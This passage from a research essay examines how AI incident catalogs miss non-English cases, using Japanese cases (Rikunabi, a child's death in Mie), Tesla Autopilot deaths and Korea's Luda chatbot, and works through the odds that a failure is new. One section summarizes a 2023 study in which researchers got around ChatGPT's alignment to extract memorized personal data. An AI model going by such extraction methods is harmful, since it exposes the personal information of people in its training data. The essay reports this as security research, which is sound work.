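| Rikunabi's predictions about students | August 26, 2019 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 | No dated check |
| Child-protection score in Mie | July 12, 2023 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 |
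| National child-protection tool | March 5, 2025 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 | No entry found on December 6, 2026 |

Like the results for the Chinese cases, these come from web searches that did not cover AIAAIC. One such search missed AIID's entry on Lee Luda, so "no entry found" is weak evidence that AIID lacks a case.

### Predicting which students would turn down a job

Rikunabi is a website where Japanese students look for jobs. Its operator, Recruit Career, used AI to predict how likely each student was to turn down a job offer, and sold the predictions to 38 large companies without the students' consent. Takechi (2023), in the Japanese-language article *The Rikunabi Case: What Came After*, points out that the companies received the predictions while still choosing whom to hire. A company could have passed over a good candidate because of a prediction that she would decline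 an offer, and she would never have known the prediction existed.

The Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection authority, was looking into the sales before the press reported them in August 2019. Takeda writes in *Overview of Rikunabi Incident and Implications for Education* that the commission questioned Recruit Career in July and objected that students would find the company's terms of use hard to understand. Recruit Career says it ended the service on August 4.

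On August 26 the commission issued a corrective recommendation to Recruit Career. MLex's *Recruit Career receives Japan privacy commission's first corrective recommendation for data misuse* (2019) reported the same day that the company had passed on the data of nearly 8,000 students without their consent. The Tokyo Labor Bureau found a breach of the Employment Security Act, according to Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019). In December the commission acted again, against both Recruit Career and its parent company, as Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) announced. Takechi describes changes to the privacy law in 2020 and the employment law in 2022 as attempts to learn from the case.

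All three official actions were therefore public in English on the day they happened, but a researcher could still have trouble finding them. MLex translates the commission's action, a 勧告 (*kankoku*), as a "corrective recommendation", while Recruit Career's own notice, *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding "Rikunabi DMP Follow"* (2019), calls it an "administrative admonishment". None of the headlines mentions AI, hiring or predictions. The regulator's name can also cause confusion, because the South Korean authority that fined Lee Luda's developer has the same name in English.

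### What the score in Mie meant

Japan's child guidance centers are public offices that investigate reports of abuse and can take a child into temporary custody. The centers in Mie Prefecture began to rethink how they assess risk after two infants died in the prefecture in 2012. *Introducing an AI-Based Child Abuse Support System in Mie Prefecture*, a set of slides by Mie's child guidance center, describes the policy they adopted first. Under this policy, a child's safety comes before a good relationship with the parents. Staff should accept that they will sometimes take a child into custody and learn later that it was unnecessary, because it is worse to leave a child at home for lack of certainty and have the child die.

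Staff started using a risk checklist in 2014. AIST, a national research institute, then built an AI tool called AiCAN from about 6,000 of the prefecture's past cases. AIST's *Development of Child Abuse Response and Decision Making Support System Employing AI* (2021) describes a tablet app that estimates how severe the abuse is and how likely it is to recur. Field tests began in July 2019, and a year later the prefecture introduced the tool in all its child guidance centers.

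The tool also showed a custody rate of 39 percent for the girl. *A Look Back at Media Coverage of AI for Child Abuse Assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025), a Japanese-language paper from the University of Osaka, explains that the tool found past cases with similar answers on the prefecture's risk assessment sheet, and that staff had taken the child into custody in 39 percent of them. The figure was neither the probability that she was being abused nor advice to leave her at home.

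A rate like this reflects past staff decisions, including mistakes, and may also reflect a shortage of beds. Kishimoto and Kudo note that centers often can't take a child in because the shelters are full, and Mie's two shelters had room for 35 children in total. If staff left some children at home for that reason, those cases would have lowered the percentage for similar children who came later.

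The governor said after the girl's death that no particular percentage decided whether a child went into custody. Under the prefecture's policy of preferring unnecessary custody to a death, 39 percent looks more like a warning, though a reader could take it as reassuring because most similar children had stayed at home.

### What the staff did with it

On February 8, 2022, the girl's nursery reported bruises on both her cheeks and both ears. She had told the nursery that her mother had hurt her. According to Mie's review committee (2024), staff from the child guidance center visited the home but spoke to the mother first, at the front door, and didn't inspect the places where the injuries had reportedly happened. The mother seemed willing to take advice. On the risk assessment sheet, staff ticked "no" for items they had not checked, and they decided against custody.

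The score, 39 percent, arrived the next day. The unchecked "no" answers may have made it too low, since the tool compared cases by the items on that sheet. The head of the center later testified that the score had felt about right at the time.

Staff did not update the score for more than a year because they had not managed to meet the mother and daughter again. Meanwhile, the girl stopped attending nursery in July 2022 and missed a health check, and the center knew about both by December. The nursery asked the center to visit. The center did not realize until May 17, 2023, that it had been unable to confirm her condition in person for about ten months. She died on May 26, and police arrested her mother the following month.

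Staff could have seen the risk without AI by checking a list of 15 grounds for considering custody, which Mie's child guidance center began using in 2014. The grounds included bruises or injuries above the neck and loss of contact with a child or parent under supervision. The girl's case met the first of these in February 2022 and seems to have met the second within months.

### What the official review concluded

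The review committee met 15 times and published its report on March 29, 2024. The report mentions AI in only two places. In the first, the committee found that staff had barely used the AI's analysis when they decided against custody. Results normally arrived the next day, and the app's login records contain no evidence that the caseworker or their superiors looked at them on the day of the decision. Staff mainly used their tablets to share photographs and notes.

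In the second, the committee recommended improving the tool and training staff to use it more. The prefecture then decided that staff should always check the AI's risk assessment. Early news stories had suggested that officials relied too much on the AI, so readers would have expected nearly the opposite remedy.

The committee mostly criticized people and procedures. Staff had trusted the mother because she behaved better in person than they expected from her history. The girl had gained almost no weight in about a year at the nursery, and none of the agencies recognized this as a sign of neglect. A new caseworker took over in spring 2022, and plans for a home visit lapsed. Mie Prefecture's *Final Draft of the Promotion Plan under the Ordinance to Protect Children from Abuse* records that the prefecture revised its child-protection ordinance in July 2025, partly in response to the review.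 The changes covered organization, cooperation between agencies and staff training.

The review has limits as evidence about the AI. The committee belonged to the prefecture's own welfare council, and Kishimoto and Kudo observe that none of its five members appears to have been an AI specialist. Its purpose was to prevent another death, not to assign responsibility. The company behind AiCAN also disputed one detail, saying its system was designed to show results immediately. The login records are still strong evidence about the day of the decision, since they don't depend on anyone's memory. They are much weaker evidence about whether the score influenced staff afterwards.

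### Why "the AI caused it" is disputed

English-language coverage began the day after the news emerged in Japan. The Japan Times (2023) wrote that the prefecture had decided against custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment of the case". Fox News described the score and the mother's cooperative attitude, then wrote, "As a result, officials did not place the girl in temporary custody". It also quoted the governor as saying that the AI's figures were only for reference. Ke went furthest in *Girl, 4, dies from abuse*, writing that officials "followed" the AI's suggestion and presenting the percentage of past cases as a "39% need" to protect her.

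Kishimoto and Kudo found that the Japanese media had also made it sound as if the score had led to the decision, and reporters at the governor's press conference on July 11 assumed the same. They argue that the AI became a "scapegoat" and that people paid less attention to the staff's judgment as a result. When the review came out, the headline of TBS NEWS DIG's *Third-Party Committee Publishes Review of Four-Year-Old's Fatal Assault* was about the center's failure to assess the risk properly and didn't mention AI.

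Staff decided to leave the girl at home before they got the score, so the claim that the score made them do so is very probably wrong.

The weaker claim that the score helped keep a bad decision in place is harder to dismiss, because the score matched what staff already thought. A score of 90 percent might have sent them back to the house. We can't test this, but the center later ignored much plainer warnings from the nursery, so a higher score might not have changed much.

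Someone could also argue that the tool failed because it raised no alarm during the following year. The prefecture had introduced it to speed up decisions about children at risk, but a tool that depends on overworked staff to enter new information will be least useful when they lose track of a family. The same facts support calling this an AI failure or a management failure.

The catalogs' definitions don't clearly include or exclude the case. AIID records allegations, so an editor could reasonably have added it in July 2023 with the word "reportedly". AIM counts indirect harm, so its software would probably have classified the first news stories as an incident. An editor who started from the committee's report could just as reasonably have left the case out. The most useful entry would include both the early reports and the committee's review.

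An entry based only on the early reports could mislead people who search the catalog for precedents. A researcher might want to know whether overreliance on a risk score has ever led to a child's death. She would find the girl in Mie and conclude that it had, although the best evidence is that staff barely looked at the score. She would then be citing the case as a precedent for a failure it didn't involve, which is the opposite of wrongly claiming that a failure is new.

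English reports of the Mie case appeared within a day, so language alone doesn't explain why the searches found no entry. AIM was picking up Japanese news that week, including a police plan to test security cameras (OECD's *Japan Police to Test AI Surveillance for Lone-Wolf Attack Prevention* (2023)). The AI Incident Database has an entry on Oregon's 2022 decision to drop an algorithm that helped officials choose which families to investigate, so child-protection tools are within its scope. Perhaps nobody submitted the Mie case, or the web search missed its entry.

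### The national tool and its "62% failure rate"

Japan's Children and Families Agency was developing a separate tool for the same decision. Kishimoto and Kudo report that it cost about 1 billion yen (roughly $6.7 million) and that the developers trained it on about 5,000 records of abuse. Staff answered 91 questions about a child, and the tool rated the need for custody and the risk of further abuse, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

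Child guidance centers in ten local governments tried the tool on 100 past cases. Their senior staff thought the custody score was too high in 13 cases and too low in 41. In another 8, the tool gave a range too wide to use. The 41 low scores are the most worrying, because a low score could persuade someone to leave a child in danger.

The form explains some of these results. Staff could record whether a child had an injury but not how bad it was. The questions also left out weight loss, although a child's weight was one of the signs that agencies in Mie had overlooked. The agency postponed the tool's release, reasoning that few centers would use it and that it might lead to wrong decisions.

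The agency had disclosed all this in a document for a council meeting in late December 2024. The newspaper Yomiuri reported it on March 3, 2025, and *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) covered it in English two days later. Most of the delay therefore came before the Japanese press reported the disclosure, and English coverage took only two more days.

The 62% figure measures how often senior staff doubted the tool's score. Staff can be wrong too, as Mie's were, and nobody seems to have established the right answer for each of the 100 cases. Yomiuri's headline nevertheless described the results as mistakes. Later, Sakamaki wrote that the tool had been "incorrect in about 60 percent of cases", and the English-language site Unseen Japan called this a "62% failure rate".

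The accounts also differ on whether the project was over. Sakamaki's headline used "postpones", while Unseen Japan used "cancels". The word in Yomiuri's headline, 見送り (*miokuri*), can mean either. The agency itself called it a postponement and planned a new version that would learn from written case notes instead of yes-or-no answers.

The centers tested the tool only on old cases and no child was harmed, so AIID unsurprisingly has no entry for it. AIM could have listed the tool as a hazard. Any catalog entry would need to distinguish it from the Mie case. The company behind AiCAN had to post a notice in March 2025 saying it had nothing to do with the national tool.

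### Japanese cases from 2026

AIM includes a fair number of recent Japanese events, and its software often applies a broad definition of an AI incident. OECD's *AI System in Japan Prevents Suicides at Train Stations and Commercial Buildings* (2026) describes software that monitors security cameras at about 40 sites for signs that someone may be suicidal, and that has reportedly helped prevent at least two suicide attempts. AIM labeled this an incident on the grounds that preventing injury is "a positive form of harm". The label looks like a mistake, since the system harmed nobody.

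Another entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Set Extortion Amount in Violent Assault by Japanese Teens* (2026), is about five teenagers in Tokyo who broke a student's nose and demanded money from him. They had asked ChatGPT how much a settlement should be, and it suggested 150,000 yen. ChatGPT influenced the sum, but there is no sign that it played a part in the beating. If so limited a role is enough for inclusion, the death in Mie would easily qualify.

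AIID's narrower rules would exclude some of the incidents AIM accepts. Reqrea, a Japanese startup, left more than a million hotel guests' passports, driver's licenses and face photographs in cloud storage that anyone could open. OECD's *AI-Powered Hotel Check-In System Exposes Over a Million Guest IDs in Japan* (2026) counts this as an AI incident because the check-in system used facial recognition. But the leak came from a misconfigured storage folder, and AIID normally leaves out ordinary access failures like this.

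Crimes seem to get into both catalogs more easily, perhaps because police and courts supply a suspect, a victim and a date. OECD's *Japanese Teacher Sentenced for Possessing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) covers a former teacher in Nagoya who received three and a half years in prison over sexual deepfakes of real pupils. According to the summary, this was the first time in Japan that such AI-made images were recognized as illegal under the child pornography laws. That claim concerns Japanese law; the failure mode was already well known from cases such as the one in Almendralejo.

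Incident 1295 in the AI Incident Database is about a 17-year-old in Osaka who allegedly used an AI-generated program to break into the servers of the company Kaikatsu Frontier. The attack may have exposed the data of 7.3 million customers. The case reached the database through an English version of a Japanese news story.

### Where the Japanese record is kept

A death like the one in Mie leaves an unusually detailed public record because Japan's child abuse prevention law provides for reviews of cases in which abuse killed or seriously harmed a child, and local governments publish the results. Chiba City's *Review Report on a Child's Death* (March 2026) concerns a baby boy who died in 2023. It was written under the same provision and, like Mie's review, says it is not meant to assign blame. AIM's four-day window for adding articles closes long before such a review comes out.

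These reports can be hard to find even in Japanese. The title of the Mie report mentions neither AI nor the tool, and the committee refers to an "app equipped with AI" rather than AiCAN. The committee also writes AI in full-width letters (ＡＩ), which some search software treats as different characters from ordinary letters. A search for the prefecture, the city of Tsu and the Japanese word for a review, 検証 (*kensho*), is more likely to work than a search for the technology.

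Minutes of local assemblies and transcripts of governors' press conferences are free to read and can supply details the press left out. Kishimoto and Kudo used the minutes of Mie's assembly to find out why the score was more than a year old. Regulators' notices are also free, but they tend to describe the law a company broke rather than how its software worked.

News articles are less dependable because regional newspapers such as the Chunichi Shimbun, which covers Mie, limit many stories to subscribers, and other stories disappear. Kishimoto and Kudo gave no sources for some expert comments they collected on the national tool because many pages were already gone. The TBS story on the Mie review survives in a copy that an archiving service saved in June 2026.

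Japan also has a public database of engineering failures, partly in English, but it covers industrial accidents, not AI. Its page on *Natural Disasters*, for example, lists oil leaks from tanks that an earthquake damaged in 1983. For AI cases, papers in free university archives are a better place to start, since those by Takechi and by Kishimoto and Kudo both follow events for years after the first headlines.

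## When absence from a catalog is evidence that a failure is new

A reviewer who searches a catalog for earlier cases of a failure and finds none has some reason to think the failure is new. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the catalog's coverage. Coverage of cases reported only in Korean or Portuguese may be so low that an empty search provides very little evidence that there were none.

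### What an empty search is worth

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 reports of failures that look new. Of these, 300 really are new, and the other 700 have an earlier case on record somewhere. The reviewers search a catalog with 80 percent coverage. They find an earlier case for 560 of the 700 old failures and nothing for the other 140. They also find nothing for the 300 new ones. Of the 440 empty searches, 300 (68 percent) concern new failures.

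With 20 percent coverage, the reviewers would find only 140 earlier cases and miss 560. New failures would make up 300 of the 860 searches that found nothing, or 35 percent.

The general formula needs two numbers. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the failure is new, and let c be the catalog's coverage of an earlier case. Then:

P(new | absent) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

An empty search multiplies the odds that the failure is new by 1/(1 − c). The table starts from p = 0.3, as in the example.

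| Coverage (c) | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the failure is new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 68% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90% |

These values are invented. A reviewer who thinks coverage is between 10 and 60 percent can conclude only that the probability is between 32 and 52 percent.

The value of c should also allow for entries that the reviewer fails to find or recognize, such as the one on Lee Luda in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Suppose a catalog lists 80 percent of earlier cases, but only half of those entries mention the failure mode. Then c is 0.4, and an empty search raises the probability that the failure is new from 30 to 42 percent.

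The starting value p is harder to justify, but Good–Turing estimation could give a rough figure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. It estimates the chance that the next item in a series will be of a new kind. In its simplest form, the estimate is the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. If 60 of a catalog's 1,000 incidents each had a failure mode found nowhere else in the catalog, the next incident would have about a 6 percent chance of showing a new one.

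A reviewer should start higher than that, because she looks only at failures that already seem unfamiliar. But the estimate treats "new to the catalog" as "new", so it has the same language gap as the catalog and can't replace a judgment about what might have happened elsewhere.

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts, one of which is treating missing data as an absence of harm. Treating a catalog search that finds nothing as proof that a failure is new would be a similar mistake.

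### One language barrier can hide every earlier case

A failure that has happened before has often happened several times, which gives the catalog more chances to list it. If there are three earlier cases, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being in the catalog, the probability that all three are missing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. An empty search then raises the probability that the failure is new from the same 30 percent to 46 percent, compared with 35 percent when there was only one earlier case to find.

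Cases in the same language are seldom independent, though. Suppose all three appeared only in Korean, and there is a 75 percent chance that no contributor to the catalog was following Korean news at the time, in which case the catalog misses all of them. If someone was following it, each case had an 80 percent chance of being included. Each case still has 20 percent coverage overall (0.25 × 0.8), but the chance of missing all three is now 0.75. An empty search raises the probability to only 36 percent, so the two extra cases add almost no evidence.

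AIID's history suggests that this kind of dependence is common. While it was English-only, AIID excluded every untranslated Korean, Chinese and Japanese story, and one editor's search of the Kosovo press later added many incidents at once.

Missed regional incidents often repeat failure modes already known from English cases. The Chinese chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan, for example, came after the Air Canada case. A reviewer who missed the Chinese case would still find the Canadian one, if the catalog listed it, and wouldn't call the failure new.

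But regional cases can cause a large share of the mistakes even if the sceptic is mostly right. Suppose 600 of the 700 old failures have an earlier case in English and the other 100 have earlier cases only in other languages. If coverage is 80 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second, the reviewers will wrongly call 120 failures in the first group new, and 80 in the second. Failures known only in other languages would then be one in seven of the old failures but 40 percent of the mistakes.

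The one-in-seven figure is invented too. To replace it with a real one, researchers would have to search several languages for the earliest case of each of many failure modes. Until somebody does, the objection is a good reason to expect fewer false claims than the number of missing incidents suggests, but we don't know how many fewer.

### What "first" can mean

Whether a missed case refutes a claim depends on what the claim is.

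| Claim | What an earlier case must show to refute it |
|---|---|
| First incident of this kind | The same failure mode, at an earlier date |
| First in a deployed product | The same failure mode in a system that people were already using |
| First explanation of the mechanism | An earlier published account of why the failure happens |
| First in a given country | An earlier case in that country |

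In the invented example of the two chatbots, the Portuguese hotel's leak refutes a claim that the Canadian bank's chatbot was the first, or the first deployed product, to reveal personal data from its training text. It doesn't refute a claim that the bank's leak was the first in Canada. It would refute a claim to be the first explanation of such leaks only if somebody in Portugal had published an earlier one.

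People often call a failure the "first known" case to be cautious. An earlier story in a Lisbon newspaper would still disprove the claim if it means that no earlier case was public anywhere. If the writer means only that they hadn't heard of an earlier case, the claim is almost impossible to disprove, but it gives readers little reason to think the failure is new.

Small changes in wording can turn a claim about one country into a claim about the world. In June 2020 *The New York Times* reported that police had arrested Robert Williams, a Michigan man, for shoplifting after a false facial recognition match. The article, which is in the AI Incident Database, called his case possibly the "first known account of an American being wrongfully arrested" because of such a match. A summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dropped "an American" and called it possibly the first known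 wrongful arrest of this kind.

In 2019, Rio de Janeiro's new facial recognition cameras mistook a woman for a fugitive. She argued with a police chief for a long time before officers realized that the real fugitive had been in prison for years. If holding her counts as an arrest, her case refutes IAPP's wording but not the newspaper's. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, was more careful, writing that Williams probably wasn't the first person wrongfully arrested this way, only the first that people were learning about.

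### Research on leaks of training data

Luda's leaks in January 2021 are a useful test because computer scientists were then studying how language models reveal their training data.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 samples of text, checked by hand 1,800 that seemed likely to be copied, and found that 604 contained passages from the training data. One included a real person's full name, address, email, phone number and fax number.

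They claimed that their attack was new, not that they had found the first chatbot that leaked personal data. Earlier attacks, they wrote, had worked only on small models in artificial conditions, or when the attacker already knew what secret to look for.

The paper came out in December 2020 and warned that a dialogue system might give out one user's phone number in reply to another user. The first reports of Luda doing something similar came a few weeks later. The paper's June 2021 version doesn't cite the Korean case. The case would have illustrated the warning vividly, but leaving it out didn't make any of the paper's claims false.

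In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a helpful assistant, and this training, known as alignment, seemed to stop it from repeating its training data. The researchers found an attack that got around the alignment and made ChatGPT emit training data about 150 times as often as normal. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200 in fees. They then checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9 percent contained personal information the model had memorized.

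None of the paper's 56 references is about Luda. The paper's main claims are that attackers can recover far more data than researchers had thought, and that alignment does not eliminate memorization. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the co-authors, describes the work as the "first large-scale attack" to extract memorized data from an aligned model in a production system.

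Luda's failure occurred in a production system nearly three years earlier, but it doesn't refute that description, because its users were having ordinary conversations rather than carrying out an attack, and its replies came from a database of stored messages rather than from text that a model had memorized. Luda would refute a broader claim that neither paper makes, such as that ChatGPT was the first public chatbot to reveal personal details from the text used to build it.

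Language probably doesn't explain the missing citation in 2023, because researchers had already written about Luda in English. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) described the leaks within a year, alongside the work on GPT-2. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) used Luda as an example of a system that revealed its training data, a month before the ChatGPT paper appeared. Nasr and colleagues may not have read this work, or they may have thought a leak without an attack wasn't relevant. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), a technical paper on attacks, cites the Korean regulator's announcement about Luda.

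Some researchers would say that none of this matters because a newspaper anecdote is not prior scientific knowledge, and they have a point when the claim is about a mechanism. Nasr and colleagues discovered a flaw in ChatGPT in July 2023. In early August, several other people independently came across the same behavior but didn't realize that the model was repeating its training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't realized it at first either. A news story about the strange output would not have made their explanation any less new.

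The objection is much weaker for claims about events. Newspapers are a normal source for whether something happened, and the catalogs rely on them too. Many regional cases also rest on more than anecdote. The Luda case is documented by a regulator's investigation and a court judgment, which is more than most AIID entries have.

### The first death in a Tesla on Autopilot

On May 7, 2016, a driver in Florida died when his Tesla Model S drove under a truck's trailer. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla called it the "first known fatality" in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot. Scientific American's *What the First Driverless Car Fatality Means for Self-Driving Tech* called the crash the first known fatal accident involving any self-driving vehicle.

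In early August, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked vehicle in Beijing, injuring no one. Fortune (2016) described the crash as Tesla's first known incident of this kind in China.

An earlier crash casts doubt on all three claims. On September 14 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Gao Yaning, 23, had died on January 20 when his Model S hit the back of a road-sweeping vehicle in Hebei province. Tesla said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot had been on, because the damaged car couldn't send its data, according to Fortune's *Tesla Says It Is Investigating a Fatal Crash in China* (2016).

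Gao's father sued. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, later carried a CCTV report that Tesla, faced with a large amount of evidence, had conceded that the car was in self-driving mode. Yicai Global covered the same report in English in February 2018 and noted that the information came from a lawyer, but that CCTV hadn't stated which side the lawyer represented. Autopilot was therefore probably on when Gao crashed in Hebei, more than three months before the Florida crash. It is less certain that Autopilot caused his death, and the police had found Gao mainly responsible.

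The order of the deaths also affects the death rate. If Tesla's 130 million miles included driving in China, there had probably been two deaths over that distance, which would double the rate readers might have calculated from Tesla's statement.

A search in Chinese in June 2016 would probably not have shown that the novelty claim was wrong. TechNode (2016) reported that the family had kept the dashcam video private because they couldn't show that Autopilot was on. No public record in any language yet connected the crash with Autopilot. After CCTV made the connection, English-language outlets reported it almost immediately, including The New York Times in *Autopilot Cited in Death of Chinese Tesla Driver* (2016).

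The AI Incident Database (AIID) later added an entry for the Hebei crash, *Incident 231*, with four reports from English-language outlets. Its title says that the Tesla "killed a road sweeper", which most readers would take to mean a person who cleans streets, but the sweeper was the vehicle that Gao hit. A reviewer scanning titles for the first death of a Tesla driver could easily miss the entry, although it names Gao as a harmed party.

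In their 2025 study of AIID, Richards and colleagues describe the Florida crash as the first recorded fatality involving a self-driving car. The copy of the database they analyzed almost certainly included the earlier Hebei crash, because that crash has a low incident number. They mention the Florida crash only in passing, as background to another researcher's work, so they had little reason to check whether it was the first. The example suggests that people can keep calling a failure the first of its kind for years after an earlier case has appeared in both the English-language press and the catalog.

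### No documented false claim so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a reviewer searching a catalog, finding nothing and publishing a false claim that a failure was new because the earlier case was in another language. The wording about facial recognition comes closest, but IAPP was summarizing a newspaper article, and nothing suggests that it consulted a catalog. The gaps in the catalogs and the calculations about empty searches make it reasonable to infer that this harm occurs, but nobody has yet shown how often.

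The lack of examples is only weak evidence that mistaken claims of novelty are rare, because exposing one requires somebody to know about the earlier case, read the later claim and publish a correction. Few people follow both Korean regulators' decisions and English-language papers on AI security. Authors also seldom describe the searches behind a phrase like "to our knowledge, the first", so it is hard to tell whether they relied on a catalog that lacked the earlier case.

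Another possible explanation is that the most serious regional cases get English coverage anyway. This is well supported, since English accounts of the girl's death in Mie, the Rikunabi decision and Renwu's investigation of delivery riders all appeared within two days.

However, a reviewer may not find a case even if it was covered in English. The web searches on December 6, 2026, found no entry for the Mie case, and the Luda entry is only partial. Foreign editors also don't choose stories by the amount of harm involved, as the attention to the Ningbo bus advertisement shows.

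English-speaking researchers have the most trouble naming regional cases that never appeared in English, so any list of examples they draw up will make English coverage look more complete than it is. English sources probably do cover disasters and scandals at large companies. They are less likely to cover a regulator's decision about an obscure firm's chatbot, which could still be the earliest record of a failure mode.

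### Rejecting work that is new

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a new finding because of a foreign story that only resembles it. If a referee in 2023 had remembered Luda and told Nasr and colleagues that everyone already knew chatbots leak personal data, the field might have learned later that alignment had not removed memorized data from ChatGPT. The two problems are easy to confuse. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* goes straight from Luda's leaks to "unintended memorization", although Luda's stored replies did not leak that way.

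Loose matching can do a lot of damage when coverage is low. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports and a catalog with 20 percent coverage, the reviewers correctly recognize 140 old failures. If they also mistake a loosely similar story for a precedent in a fifth of the cases where they find no real one, they will reject 60 of the 300 new failures. They will reject another 112 reports that do describe old failures, but on the basis of false matches. Of their 312 rejections, 60 are mistakes, or 19 percent.

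A reviewer is more likely to make this mistake when she can't read the language a story is written in, since she may have only a headline or a machine-translated summary to compare with the new work. For example, early accounts made the Mie and Ctrip cases look like firmer precedents than the later review and appeal judgment supported.

Before rejecting a claim, a reviewer should therefore check that the earlier case has the same failure mode and meets the conditions in the claim, such as "in a deployed product" or "without access to the model". She should also check whether a later investigation changed the account. If the earlier case is only partly similar, she can ask for a citation and a narrower claim. Nasr and colleagues could have mentioned Luda in one sentence without changing their results.

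## How to search for earlier cases in several languages, and what it finds

A reviewer who finds nothing in a catalog can search local-language records directly. This takes hours, compared with minutes for a catalog search, and most of the effort goes into choosing search terms and sources.

### The steps

1. Describe the failure without naming a product or company. "A chatbot tells one person another person's address, taken from private messages used to build it" could match a case anywhere. A query with "ChatGPT" in it would miss most cases from before ChatGPT existed.
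2. Choose languages by where companies deploy that kind of system, not by how many people speak them. For software that sets delivery riders' deadlines, Chinese and Portuguese would come early because Meituan operates in both China and Brazil.
3. Find out what people there call the failure. A literal Chinese translation of "algorithmic price discrimination" would find law articles but miss many complaints from customers, who write 大数据杀熟. Reading two or three local articles on a related subject is a quick way to pick up such terms.
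4. Search the press, regulators' decisions, court judgments and company notices separately. Each uses its own vocabulary, and in a general web search the press tends to crowd out the rest.
5. Read the original of any promising result, or ask someone who knows the language to check it, including its date and any later ruling.
6. Keep a log of each query, with its date, the source searched and the number of results opened. Empty searches belong in it too. *PRISMA-S*, a standard for reporting the literature searches behind systematic reviews, is a good model.
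7. Decide in advance when to stop. One earlier case that meets all the conditions of the claim ends the search. Otherwise, stop when new queries return only cases already seen or when the time set aside runs out, and note in the log which it was.

A native speaker who knows the subject can help with nearly every step. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, call working with such speakers the most effective approach and recommend planning the project with them and crediting them properly, for example as coauthors. The team also trained its own searchers, who each had to sort 51 English papers, 14 of them relevant, and got feedback before starting on the papers for the study.

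### A worked search for a chatbot that reveals personal data

Suppose a reviewer wants to check whether the invented Canadian bank's chatbot was the first to reveal personal data from its training conversations. She searches in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, choosing the last three because companies where those languages are spoken run large messaging apps and popular chatbots. Nothing about the bank suggests searching in Portuguese, so she will miss the invented hotel in Portugal however well she searches in the other languages.

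Her Korean queries might look like this:

| Query | Meaning | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 챗봇 개인정보 유출 | chatbot, personal information leak | Press |
| 카카오톡 대화 인공지능 학습 | KakaoTalk conversations, AI training | Press, company notices |
| 인공지능 채팅 서비스 제재 | AI chat service, sanction | Legal articles |
| 개인정보보호위원회 챗봇 과징금 | Personal Information Protection Commission, chatbot, penalty | Regulator |
| 챗봇 가명처리 손해배상 | chatbot, pseudonymization, damages | Courts |

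None of these queries includes the name of the chatbot, Lee Luda, or its developer. Once she finds the names in a result, she can add 챗봇 이루다 ("chatbot Luda") and 스캐터랩 ("Scatter Lab"). She shouldn't search for 이루다 alone, because it is also an ordinary Korean verb meaning "to achieve".

A Korean article on the website of the law firm Shin & Kim discusses the regulator's decision under headings about an "AI chat service", so someone scanning headings for 챗봇 ("chatbot") could miss it. The article also shortens the commission's name to 개보위. Spacing varies too, so it helps to search for both 가명처리 and 가명 처리 ("pseudonymization").

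In Korean script the chatbot's name has one spelling. English sources have at least five:

- Lee Luda, in Kim's article for The Korea Times
- Luda, in the title of the AI Incident Database (AIID) entry
- Iruda, in the account by the Future of Privacy Forum
- Irooda, in the headline of Bu's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*, although the article itself uses Iruda
- Luda Lee, in the subtitle of *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022)

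This can make an entry look absent. In one saved copy of the AI Incident Database entry, the title, the description and the headlines of all 13 attached reports used "Luda" or "Lee Luda", or no name. A reviewer who had learned of the case as "Iruda" and searched titles for that word would have found nothing. Another version of the title, on the database's *Luda* page, adds "Reportedly" and "in South Korea" but spells the name the same way. Browsing wouldn't have helped much either, because the three "similar incidents" listed in the entry were Microsoft's Tay, a Russian chatbot that praised Stalin, and Twitter's image cropping, none of which is about leaked messages.

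The search ends with a case from January 2021 that disproves the broad claim about the bank, but not a narrower claim about a model reciting memorized text.

An English query might have been enough here, since Kim and Bu both wrote about the leak in English. Bu's article covers a January 12, 2021, petition accusing Scatter Lab of failing to mask personal information. The Korean sources would mainly help the reviewer confirm what leaked and what the regulator objected to. Korean queries would matter more for a case that, like the Portuguese hotel's, had no English account.

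### Evidence from conservation and medicine

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured what searching in several languages finds for AI incidents. Researchers in other fields have measured what non-English sources add, and their results at first seem to disagree.

In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for documents on conservation from 2014. Of the 75,513 they found, 35.6 percent were not in English.

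For the 2021 study, 38 native speakers went through 419,679 papers in 16 languages other than English, looking for tests of measures to protect wildlife and habitats. They found 1,234. The English-language collection used for comparison had 4,412, so the other languages added 28 percent.

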